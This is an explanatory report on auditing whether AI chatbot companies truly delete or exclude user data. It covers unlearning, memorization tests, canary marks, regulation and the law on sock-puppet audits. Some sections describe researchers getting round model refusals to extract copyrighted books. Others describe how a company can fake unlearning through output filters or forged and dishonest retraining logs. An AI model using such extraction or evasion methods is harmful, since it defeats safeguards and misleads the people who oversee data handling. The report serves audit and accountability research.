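Deletion tests deal with text that a model was trained on, whereas opt-out tests look for text that should never have reached it. Suppose the company trained a model on the woman's chat about her epilepsy while it was entitled to. She later asks for deletion, and the company replies that it has removed the chat from both its logs and its model. She can't search the weights for her message, so she has to judge the claim by how the model behaves or by what the company shows her of its removal procedure.

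### What it means for a model to hold data

A model has memorized a passage if training made it assign the passage an unusually high probability, so that its weights encode information about the passage. Extraction means prompting a model until it reproduces a memorized passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a passage can be in the weights even if no prompt reliably extracts it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the same point in discussing copyright, and cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Most chats probably leave nothing that anyone could recover, but a user can't tell whether hers is an exception.

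The surest form of machine unlearning is exact unlearning, in which the company discards the model and trains a new one without the deleted data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes a version that takes less computation. The company splits its training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the weights of the existing model. This takes far less computation, but some influence of the deleted data may remain.

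The standard criterion compares the changed model with a retrained one. Training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so even two honest retraining runs produce different models, and the criterion has to compare probabilities. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, give the usual definition. Let *U* be the model after unlearning, *R* a model retrained without the deleted data, and *S* any set of possible models. Then

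P(*U* in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*R* in *S*) + δ,

and the same must hold with *U* and *R* swapped. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier for one model than for the other, so nobody could reliably tell them apart. If ε is 5, an outcome could be 148 times likelier, which is hardly a guarantee.

### The missing comparison model

To apply this criterion, the woman would need a version of the chatbot trained on the same data except her chat. Only the company has the data and computers to make one, and it would rarely pay to do so for a single request.

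Researchers often use a shortcut based on membership inference, checking whether a score can separate the deleted records from records the model never saw. If it does no better than guessing (an AUC near 0.5), they conclude that unlearning worked. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this shortcut on a scale small enough to allow retraining. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records each, then repeated the process without 200 of them. The shortcut should have given the repeated runs an AUC near 0.5. It did on text from scientific papers, but on book passages the AUC was as low as 0.122, so an auditor relying on it would have wrongly accused a company that had removed the records.

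The likely cause was a bad comparison group. The original models had probably seen the deleted book passages in pretraining, but not the comparison passages that stood in for unseen text. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison passages with unused ones from the same pool as the deleted passages, one model's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

The shortcut can also err in the company's favor. A badly damaged model treats all text alike, so it can score near 0.5 without having selectively unlearned anything. Gulati and Wunder therefore also required that the deleted records move at least halfway to where retraining would have put them, and that the model keep working on everything else. They tried three approximate unlearning methods on the scientific text, and no configuration passed.

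An auditor who planted text in advance is better placed than someone asking a model about her own life. Only the auditor has a canary pair, and so can compare how the model treats the planted text with how it treats an equivalent text it never saw.

### Looking for facts about one person

Many people care more about what a model can reveal about them to strangers than about a particular passage. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a test for this called WikiMem. It has over 5,000 statements with blanks for a person and a value. They cover 243 kinds of fact from Wikidata, a public database, including occupation, blood type and criminal convictions.

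The test doesn't ask the model any questions. It measures how likely the model finds a statement such as "Jana Horáková speaks Czech", then substitutes up to 100 other languages and measures again. If the true value comes first, the model may have learned it. But a model could guess that someone with that name speaks Czech without ever having encountered her, so Staufer calibrates the likelihoods:

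score(*v*) = [*L*(anyone, *v*) − *L*(person, *v*)] − [*L*(anyone, *v*) − average *L*(similar names, *v*)].

Here *L* is the negative log-likelihood of the statement with value *v*, which is lower for likelier statements. "Anyone" is a generic subject such as "this person", and the similar names are scrambled versions of the real one, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. Staufer gives both brackets equal weight, so the two "anyone" terms cancel, and the score is how much likelier a value becomes when the statement contains the real name instead of a scrambled one. This comparison removes the guess about Czech only if the scrambled names still look Czech.

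Staufer tested 15 open models, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. The test covered each person's occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Each fact appeared in 11 phrasings, and Staufer counted it as memorized only if the true value came first in all of them. By that standard, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorized 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others.

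Accepting a fact when any one phrasing succeeds raises the first figure to over 80% for every kind of fact. Neither rule is obviously right. A stranger who wants to know where someone was born can rephrase the question as often as they like, which favors the lenient rule. But allowing 11 attempts also makes it more likely that the model gets a fact right by guessing.

For someone checking a deletion, the test has three main drawbacks. All 200 people have Wikidata entries, so the results are weak evidence about private individuals. The test also needs the model's probabilities. Staufer notes that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct these through repeated queries, but did not try this on a commercial model. Finally, a fact may have come from many web pages, so a birthplace that remains in the model after a deletion request doesn't show that the company kept a particular chat. The test is best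 suited to a case where the woman told her secret only to the chatbot.

### Right answers that a model never memorized

A model can get a fact about someone right because the answer is common. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), researchers had models that handle both images and text unlearn individual people, then tried several ways to recover what the models had known. On average, they recovered gender in 100% of cases, medication in 98.67% and nationality in 82.67%. The rates were much lower for details unique to one person, at 41.33% for dates of birth, 32% for addresses and 30.67% for ID numbers. The medication rate was so high because 41 of the 60 people took none, so "none" was usually right.

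An auditor should therefore choose facts that few people share and test whether the model connects them to the person. Asking in both directions helps. After one unlearning method, models could name the right attribute for a person in only 4% to 40% of the cases they had answered correctly before, but some link from the attribute back to the person remained.

Models can also reproduce ordinary text they were never trained on. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of comparable passages it had not. By that comparison, about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. They also used an existing technique, which searches for a prompt that produces a chosen sentence, to make Llama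 2 13B, a 2023 model, output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals.

They propose ranking each candidate against matched controls that the model can't have seen, much as an auditor can rank a canary against withheld strings. Suppose the woman told the chatbot the date of her first seizure, the drug she takes and the dose. She could write 99 alternatives with other dates, drugs and doses, and measure the probability the model assigns to each version. If her true details get a higher probability than all 99, the p-value is 0.01. But the alternatives have to be as plausible as the truth. If she takes the most common epilepsy drug at the usual dose and picks the alternatives at random, a model with some medical knowledge would assign the true version a higher probability even if it had never trained on her chats.

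Like canary tests, this method limits false alarms but not misses. An auditor who can see only a model's answers may have no chance of finding text the model did memorize. Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a 50-token passage from a book could be enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized it. At that probability, an auditor could not repeat a prompt enough times to expect the passage to appear.

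### Text recovered from commercial models

Extraction from a deployed chatbot is still possible in some cases. The best-known early example dates from 2023, when researchers used simple, repetitive prompts to make ChatGPT output training text verbatim. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four newer commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly exact stretches. These were the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

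| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of the researchers' other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The companies have since released newer models, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app by late November 2025. But when the researchers' 90-day disclosure period ended that December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

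A famous novel is far more likely to be extracted from a model than a chat that a user typed once, because copies and quotations of the novel appear all over the web and repetition makes memorization more likely. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most relevant to deletion requests, because the model refused to continue the text when asked directly, although nearly the whole book was in its weights. If a company responded to a deletion request by training its model to refuse, an auditor who only asked directly could not tell that the data was still there.

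### Marking data before asking for deletion

Users can mark their data in advance so that they can later test whether a company has deleted it. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a scheme for doing this, which later papers call Athena. It was designed for classifiers, models that sort images or texts into categories. Each participating user invents a private mark, such as four particular words or pixels, adds it to some of their data, and labels that data with a category of their choice. A model trained on this data learns to answer with that category whenever the mark appears. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new examples that contain the mark. If the model still gives the chosen category far more often than chance would explain, the company has probably kept the data.

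Suppose that a model gives the chosen category 80% of the time if the company kept the data and 10% of the time if it did not. The user sends 20 marked examples and decides beforehand to accuse the company if at least 7 produce the chosen category. The number that do follows a binomial distribution. The probability of accusing a company that deleted the data is

C(20,7) × 0.1⁷ × 0.9¹³ + … + C(20,20) × 0.1²⁰ ≈ 0.0024,

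or about 1 in 420. The probability of clearing a company that kept it is

C(20,0) × 0.2²⁰ + … + C(20,6) × 0.8⁶ × 0.2¹⁴ ≈ 0.0000018,

or about 1 in 540,000.

These odds depend heavily on the two response rates. In one of Sommer and colleagues' experiments, a classifier sorted news articles into four categories, so it gave the chosen category about 25% of the time by chance. At that rate, the threshold of 7 would lead users to falsely accuse an honest company 21% of the time. If training had left a weaker mark, with a response rate of 30%, a company that kept the data would pass the test 61% of the time. Users therefore have to measure both rates. They can measure the higher one by testing their mark soon after training and the lower one by testing a mark they never used. They should take both measurements close to the time of the deletion request, because later training can overwrite a mark.

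In experiments where 5% of users marked half of their data, 30 queries kept the false positive and false negative rates below one in a thousand. A standard defense against such marks cut the rate at which image classifiers responded to them from at least 94% to between 67% and 85%, which was still high enough to detect retained data.

The scheme would be much harder to use on a chatbot. The experiments had between 500 and 3,383 users, so each user supplied a noticeable share of the training data, whereas a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Chatbot users also can't label their data. They could at most reward an unusual style of answer, as in the Google researchers' simulations of training on uploaded documents. The company must also not know who is asking, or it could answer that user with a different model.

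### Passing the test without unlearning

A company that wants to look compliant can leave the model's weights unchanged and block the answers, as OpenAI appears to have done with the six names that ChatGPT would not produce. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes a far more refined filter as a legitimate way to handle deletion requests. The company keeps its original model and makes a copy that has unlearned the data. The original drafts every answer. If a draft is much more likely under the original than under the copy, it probably draws on deleted data, so the system rejects it and writes another without the words that led to the rejection.

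In tests, the system answered questions about deleted data much as a retrained model would, and attackers could hardly tell which data users had asked to delete. An outsider would probably conclude that the deletion had worked, even though every answer still starts with a model trained on the deleted data.

Tiwary and colleagues also want companies to give users evidence of deletion. The company would measure how much each text's probability dropped from the original model to the copy, and show that it dropped far more for the deleted texts than for the rest. If an unlearning method doesn't make the difference clear enough, they train the copy further to widen it. The measurement shows that the company processed a particular user's data. It can't show that the company stopped using the original model, and users would have to trust the company to compute it honestly.

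Auditors could instead ask for a log of the retraining and rerun it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even this may not prove the model was retrained without the woman's chat. Models learn in small steps, each based on the average effect of a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same effect. A company could therefore write a log that omits her chat but still leads to the weights it already has. If the same weights could have arisen with or without her chat, inspecting them can't show whether the company deleted anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it ran a suitable procedure, and only if outsiders can scrutinize that procedure.

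Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, showed how a dishonest company might exploit this. They built two kinds of fake unlearning and tried them on small image classifiers:

| What the company does | Does it pass a rerun of the log? | Does it pass an Athena-style test? | Score on deleted images (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | 100% |
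| Retrains honestly | Yes | Yes | 83.6% |
| Retrains dishonestly, choosing data that imitates the deleted data | Yes, exactly | Yes, 99.7% of the time or more | 82.4–83.8% |
| Forges a log from the original training | Yes, if the auditor tolerates small errors | Almost never | 100% |

The last column seems to weaken the claim in the paper's title. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs, and the score measures how well a model classifies the ones it was supposed to unlearn. Dishonest retraining fooled both checks, but the resulting model classified the deleted photographs about as well as one that had never seen them. Dishonest retraining also took slightly longer than honest retraining, so it would save the company no computing time. The forged log did preserve everything the model had learned, but the marks exposed it. The results were less clear on handwritten digits, where one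 version of dishonest retraining scored 98.2% on the deleted images, between honest retraining (96.4%) and the original model (99.5%).

### How hard it is to forge a training log

Later researchers found forgery harder than Thudi and colleagues had suggested. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) summarizes two earlier replies. Baluta and colleagues showed that tiny rounding errors grow during training, which makes an exact forgery unrealistic. Suliman and colleagues found that forged batches usually cause larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does, so an auditor could notice them.

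Dixit and colleagues then calculated how rare usable forgeries are. They considered the set of all data points that could replace a deleted one while changing the training step by at most a tolerance ε (not the ε in the definition of unlearning). Under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as ε^((*d* − *r*)/2), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the data and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. With *d* = 102 and *r* = 2, the exponent is 50, so making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. Anyone who had such a point would almost certainly have constructed it, and it would probably look odd beside real data.

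There is good reason to think auditors could catch forged logs if they could see the training batches and had a sample of normal data to compare them with. This applies less to dishonest retraining, which uses real examples and a genuine training run and so doesn't need a close match at each step. None of this helps an outsider who has only a chat window, because companies don't publish their training logs.

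### What closer access adds

Several audit methods from 2026 assume an auditor who can see more than the chatbot's answers.

| What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Answers or probabilities from the current model | Testing for facts and marks |
| The same from the models before and after the deletion | Measuring which texts lost probability |
| Weights and internal signals | Looking for traces that the answers don't reveal |
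| The ability to rerun training and unlearning | Testing the unlearning method on deletions the auditor chose |

An outsider can sometimes get part of what the second row describes by saving test results before making a request, or by querying an older version that the company still offers to developers. But comparing two versions can itself leak private information by revealing whose data the company deleted. Gulati and Wunder also warn that such comparisons work less well when deletions are rare. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the deleted records and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one record in 101 was deleted, only about 14% of the flagged records will be deleted ones.

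Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for "shallow unlearning", in which the model's answers change but the information stays. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal signals to recognize the texts it was supposed to have unlearned. The classifiers could still recognize the texts after every major unlearning method in the study, even when the usual tests of the model's answers suggested success. The more information the original and unlearned models still shared about the deleted texts, the easier it was for known attacks to reconstruct them. An auditor who uses this method should run the same classifier on a model that never saw the texts, because the classifier could also be detecting differences in the texts' content.

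Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the method a company uses rather than one particular deletion. The auditor repeatedly trains a model, unlearns a random part of its data and guesses from the result which part it was. If the guesses are better than a given ε would allow, the true ε must be larger. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds on ε, so the audit did not contradict their guarantees. Popular methods without a guarantee often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. At ε = 50 the definition rules out almost nothing, because it allows an outcome to be about 5 × 10²¹ times likelier for one model than for the other.

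The experiments used a set of small photographs and the works of Shakespeare. Retraining a commercial chatbot many times would be far too expensive, but a company could let an auditor test its unlearning method on a smaller model. A good result would be evidence that the method works, but it would not prove that the company applied it to the woman's chat.

### How often a regulator should test

Even a reliable test works only if someone uses it, and a company can weigh the loss in model quality from unlearning against the risk of a fine. Lin and colleagues model this as a game in which the company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn (the ε in the definition) and a regulator chooses how many independent tests to run. If any test fails, the company pays a fine and has to unlearn properly. The loss in model quality is *G*η²/ε, where η is the share of the company's data that users have asked it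 to delete and *G* depends on the model. If deletion requests double, the company has to quadruple ε to keep the loss from growing.

The regulator may then be able to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase, because a company that unlearns less thoroughly is easier to catch. Lin and colleagues also find that the regulator does better by announcing its testing policy in advance than by keeping it secret, since the company can then adjust its behavior. In their simulations, announcing the policy left both the regulator and the company better off.

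Announcing tests seems sensible, but the first result is weak grounds for cutting inspections. The formula for lost quality comes from theory about models much simpler than chatbots, and most unlearning methods with guarantees work only for such models. The analysis also assumes that a regulator has a test that catches weak unlearning with a known probability. If the company can filter the model's answers, the regulator has no such test unless it can examine the model without the filter.

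### Whether weights contain personal data

Whether a company has to unlearn anything depends partly on whether a model's weights count as personal data under the GDPR. European regulators disagree on this, as Staufer summarizes. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that language models store statistical relationships between tokens rather than personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It held that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", and that companies have to assess whether someone could extract personal data by means they are reasonably likely to use. According to Lin and colleagues, the Board has also been looking into how unlearning could become part of the rules on deletion.

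Under the Board's approach, the legal answer can differ from one model to another, and tests like those above become evidence for it, so the choice of test matters a great deal. Llama 3.1 held most of the facts that Staufer checked about well-known people if a fact counts as extractable when at least one phrasing of a question produces it, but fewer than half if every phrasing must produce it. A passage that would appear once in 10²⁷ attempts is presumably not extractable by any reasonable means, though the company could still find it in its own model by computing its probability.

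Copyright law may treat the question differently. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court, in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI, held that both the text memorized in a model's weights and its reproduction in the model's output can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. It doesn't decide what counts as personal data, but a company that accepted it would find it harder to argue that its weights contain only statistics.

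## Whether auditors may test companies this way

Sending rights requests mainly to see how a company responds, sometimes under invented names, can raise problems under data protection, contract and computer-crime law, and in research ethics. For requests from real people, the main legal question is whether a company can refuse a request because of its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered much of that question in March 2026.

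### Requests made to test a company

The case began when a man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, an optician in Germany. Thirteen days later he asked the company for access to his data, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026). The company refused and he sought damages. The optician argued that the man had a record of doing this and only wanted the money, according to Covington's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access* (2026).

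The GDPR lets companies refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and its main example is repetition. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the court held that even a first request can be excessive, but it set a demanding test. The company must show that the person's purpose was not to learn how it uses their data and check that the use is lawful, so that they could protect their rights. It must also show an abusive intention, such as "artificially creating the conditions laid down for obtaining an advantage from that regulation". Its evidence can include public information that the person has sent access requests to many companies and then claimed compensation.

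An auditor has a good argument that requests made to test compliance are not abusive. Checking whether a company uses data lawfully is the purpose the court protects, and an auditor who publishes the results and claims no money gains no advantage from the GDPR. The company would also have to prove abuse, and *CJEU*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes that burden as high.

A company could argue that a seeded account resembles the newsletter subscription because the auditor becomes a customer only to ask for data. It could add that the auditor wants material for a paper, not protection of their own rights. A researcher's publications may also reveal hundreds of earlier requests, as with the University of California, Irvine, researcher who wrote to 454 data brokers.

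The auditor's argument seems stronger, because an unusual motive is not necessarily abusive, and the court singled out a pattern of requests followed by claims for money. But the court was not ruling on a research audit, so a company could still contest the point.

Volunteers who already use a chatbot and want to see their data are the safest requesters. Paying them carries a small risk, since a company could say that they made the request only for the fee. Auditors can reduce this risk by paying volunteers for their time regardless of how the company replies, and by letting them keep the copy of their data. It also seems wise for requesters to give up any claim for compensation. The court confirmed that people can claim compensation when a company violates their right of access, even for the loss of control over their data. But they must have suffered the harm, and their own conduct must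 not be its main cause. Someone who planted the data on purpose would struggle to meet either condition.

In a covert audit, the company usually doesn't know why someone is asking and has no reason to call the request abusive. If it does refuse a request as abusive, the GDPR requires it to explain why within a month. The auditor should record these reasoned refusals separately from unanswered requests and report how many there were.

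### The proposal to narrow the right of access

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further than the court in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*. An explanatory passage would also require companies to prove abuse only to a "reasonable level". The article calls the practical effect speculative, because a company would still have to show abuse and not just that the person had another purpose.

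noyb reads the proposal more pessimistically. In noyb's *Digital Omnibus*, it warns that the wording would probably exclude requests made for research or journalism. An auditor could reply that testing compliance is a data protection purpose. The weak point is the word "their", since an audit protects users in general more than it protects the data of the person who asks.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful uses of data. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes some evidence for this, a study for the European Trade Union Institute that examined how four successful workplace cases would have gone under the proposed rules. In one, six Uber drivers had requested data on how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings.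 In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ordered Uber, and the ride company Ola in a similar case, to disclose specified data and explain some automated decisions. The researchers think drivers would find this harder under the new rules, because a company could say they were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The prediction comes from a trade union body, but the drivers did use access requests much as auditors do, to find out what a company would not otherwise tell them.

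The EU's data protection authorities also objected. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they support clearer rules on abuse but don't think a request's having a purpose other than data protection should help to define it. They wanted the law to look for an abusive intention instead, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. Another law firm, Abreu Advogados (2026), adds that they cited earlier rulings under which people can use the right of access for various purposes without giving a reason. In 2023, for example, the court held that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

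National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved in that direction in the Council's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026). The draft replaced the wording about purposes with "an abusive intention" that the company must demonstrate. It also removed a sentence that would have treated "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive. That sentence could have covered an auditor's letter asking for every category of data a chatbot company might hold.

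Two other parts of the June draft could still affect audits. The Commission's new ground applied only to access requests, but the governments' version covers every kind, including deletion and objection. The draft also gives an example of abuse in which people send excessive numbers of identical or similar requests solely to harm a company. Thirty volunteers who send the same letter would fit the first half of that description, so they should be able to show that they did not intend harm.

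The governments agreed on their final position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position would make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but that the Council's announcement left open how much easier.

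The same position would help people who test objections to AI training. It would amend the GDPR to say that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Cornelißen notes that people could then object to any use of their data for AI, whatever legal basis the company chose. The right to object currently depends on that basis.

None of this was law in early December 2026. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects this to happen in February 2027, too late for EU leaders' goal of a deal by the end of 2026. noyb's *Ranking* counts over 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament have proposed on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. Until the institutions agree, auditors can rely on the GDPR as it stands and the test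 from the Brillen Rottler case.

### What an invented person can ask for

Data protection laws protect real people, so an invented person has no rights under them. The tester who plays that person may have rights, as Samarin and colleagues argued for their own testers in California. The argument is plausible in the EU too if the tester opened the account, typed the messages and used their own internet connection. A company could still argue that an invented epilepsy diagnosis isn't health data because it doesn't describe a real person's health.

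The argument doesn't apply to someone who has never used the service. A data broker that ignored a request from one of the UC Irvine team's two invented people arguably violated nobody's rights. The missing response still shows how the broker treats a request that looks real, so the auditor can report the response rate but should be cautious about calling each missing answer a violation.

Identity checks set a firmer limit. California's rules are strictest when someone without an account asks for the specific pieces of information a business holds about them. The business must then verify the person's identity to "a reasonably high degree of certainty". It may do so by matching at least three pieces of information and obtaining a declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, that the requester is the person the data concerns. An auditor who signs under a false identity would be making a false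 statement under penalty of perjury, which is a felony in California. Good intentions would not excuse this, or the use of forged identity documents.

| Request | Invented stranger | Invented customer, run by a real resident | Real volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, with an account | Not possible | Suitable, through the login | Suitable |
| Access, without an account | Unsuitable if the company wants a declaration or ID | Not applicable | Suitable; the volunteer can sign truthfully |
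| Deletion | Shows only how the company replies | Suitable, through the login | Suitable |
| Opt-out from sale (California) | Shows only how the company replies | Suitable | Suitable |
| Training opt-out in settings | Not possible | Suitable | Suitable |
| Complaint to a regulator | Not possible | Only in the tester's own name | Suitable |

Seeded accounts suit most tests of a chatbot. To test requests about data the company scraped from the web, auditors need real people, because only a real person can truthfully state their identity and has a history on the web to ask about.

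### Fake accounts and contracts

Anyone who opens a chatbot account agrees to the company's terms of service. These commonly require accurate registration details and forbid automated extraction of the chatbot's answers and attempts to get around usage limits. Registering a sock puppet under a false name can break the rule on registration details. If software operates the account, it may also break the rules on extraction and usage limits.

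The usual penalty for breaking a company's terms of use is losing the account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. A company can also sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn sued hiQ, a data analytics firm that copied public profiles, and in 2022 a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. An auditor who types a hundred messages into a few accounts causes much less loss than hiQ, whose business depended on the copied data. But an academic may be unable to afford to defend against even a weak lawsuit, so the threat of one can end a study.

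Auditors can avoid some of these problems with little effort. They can type by hand and open accounts in their own names, if nothing in the name reveals the research. They then need to invent only what they type, and few terms of service require users to tell a chatbot the truth about everyday details such as their pets. The main drawback is that a company could recognize a tester's name, but using volunteers with no public link to privacy research largely avoids this.

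### When a test could become a computer crime

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms would violate it. In 2020, a federal court in Washington considered a plan to test hiring websites for discrimination using fake profiles and job listings, and held that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself violate the law. The lead plaintiff was Sandvig, who had helped to propose sock-puppet audits.

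The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in 2021, when it held in *Van Buren v. United States* that a police officer who took money to look up a license plate had not exceeded his access, because his job already let him use the database. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites against the sites' terms is not enough for federal charges. This policy does not bind the states, which have their own computer-crime laws, and it doesn't stop companies from suing. According to the 2025 paper on anti-fraud laws and computer science research, researchers who misrepresent who they are may face fraud laws even when the computer-crime laws don't apply.

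An auditor faces more legal risk once the company tells them to stop. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. If a company bans an auditor's account, the auditor should therefore get legal advice before opening another.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access to a computer system "without right" if the person gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble excludes cases where the only wrong is breaking a user policy or terms of service, so auditors who send ordinary messages from an ordinary account seem safe under the directive. But national laws can be stricter. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for instance, doesn't require the person to have gotten past any security measure.

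Some tests for memorized text carry more legal risk. Ahmed and colleagues had to get around two commercial models' refusals before they could extract a novel from them. American copyright law separately forbids getting around technical locks on protected works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, partly because companies' terms and account bans, rather than that law, seemed to cause most of the researchers' difficulties. Researchers are therefore unsure whether such tests are legal.

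A company could accuse auditors who plant canaries of data poisoning, and computer-crime laws also cover deliberate damage to data. It is hard to call a few dozen harmless messages damage when the company chose to collect them. But if a test finds that a model has learned a canary, a false statement has entered a product that other people use. Auditors should therefore invent only facts that could not mislead anyone about anything important, such as the origin of a nonexistent pie, and never a drug dose or a claim about a real person.

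### Protection for good-faith researchers

In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer two kinds of safe harbor. The legal one would be a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. The technical one would be a promise not to suspend those testers' accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

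An auditor needs both promises, because a company that promised only not to sue could still end a two-year canary test by closing the accounts. The group suggested that independent organizations, such as universities, could help decide which researchers qualify, because a company has an interest in excluding its critics.

A safe harbor designed for safety testing may fit rights audits poorly. Safety testers typically look for dangerous outputs or security flaws and may not mind if the company knows they are testing. Rights auditors who have to register with the company first lose the covertness that makes mystery shoppers and sock puppets useful. Registering instead with an independent body that withholds their names from the company until the audit ends would solve this. The safe harbor should also explicitly cover invented users and privacy tests, since a company could otherwise claim that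 using a false name is a sign of bad faith. Even then, one company's safe harbor would not protect auditors from prosecutors or other companies.

### The Princeton emails

In December 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands emailed website operators to ask how they handled access requests under the GDPR and the CCPA. Some recipients thought the emails were legal threats.

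The researchers wanted to learn how online services had implemented the two laws. According to Princeton University's page for the study, an automated system looked for each site's contact address for data requests, and some emails could reach the wrong place. The principal investigator, Jonathan Mayer, said the team took its recipients from a list of popular websites and public datasets of online trackers, according to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. Owners of personal websites also received the emails, and some companies reportedly hired lawyers to answer them.

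MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that many of the emails did not mention Princeton or research and asked for a reply within 45 days. But one that Princeton University (2021) sent on December 14 introduced the senders as Princeton researchers and asked a few questions about the site's privacy practices.

The team stopped the study after complaints spread online. On December 18, Mayer apologized on Princeton University's page and wrote of being "dismayed" that the emails had come across as security risks or legal threats. The team later said it would delete the data and tell recipients to disregard the emails. Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* argues that the episode may have made it harder for ordinary people to use their rights, presumably because companies that received fake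 inquiries may distrust real ones.

The UC Irvine researchers hid who they were for much the same reason that Princeton's team posed as consumers, to see how companies treat ordinary people. The two projects differed more in whom they wrote to and what they asked:

| | Princeton and Radboud, 2021 | UC Irvine, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Popular websites and trackers, some of them run by individuals | Data brokers on a state register |
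| Message | Questions about procedures | The rights requests that the law provides for |
| Duty to answer | Doubtful for many recipients | Clear for a real person's request |
| Channel | Addresses that software had found | Mostly the brokers' own forms and addresses |

Registered brokers must maintain a process for rights requests, so one more is ordinary work. The owner of a hobby website has no such process, may not fall under either law, and can't easily tell a student's question from the first step of a lawsuit. The 45-day limit made this worse because it is California's deadline for answering actual requests, and the emails did not request anyone's data.

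An audit of large AI companies avoids most of these problems because the companies have privacy staff and published ways to submit requests. Auditors should still send only requests that the law or the company's promises provide for, and should threaten a complaint only if they mean to file one. After the audit, they should tell the company which requests were part of it and give it a chance to correct mistakes before publication. They also need a plan for stopping early if something goes wrong.

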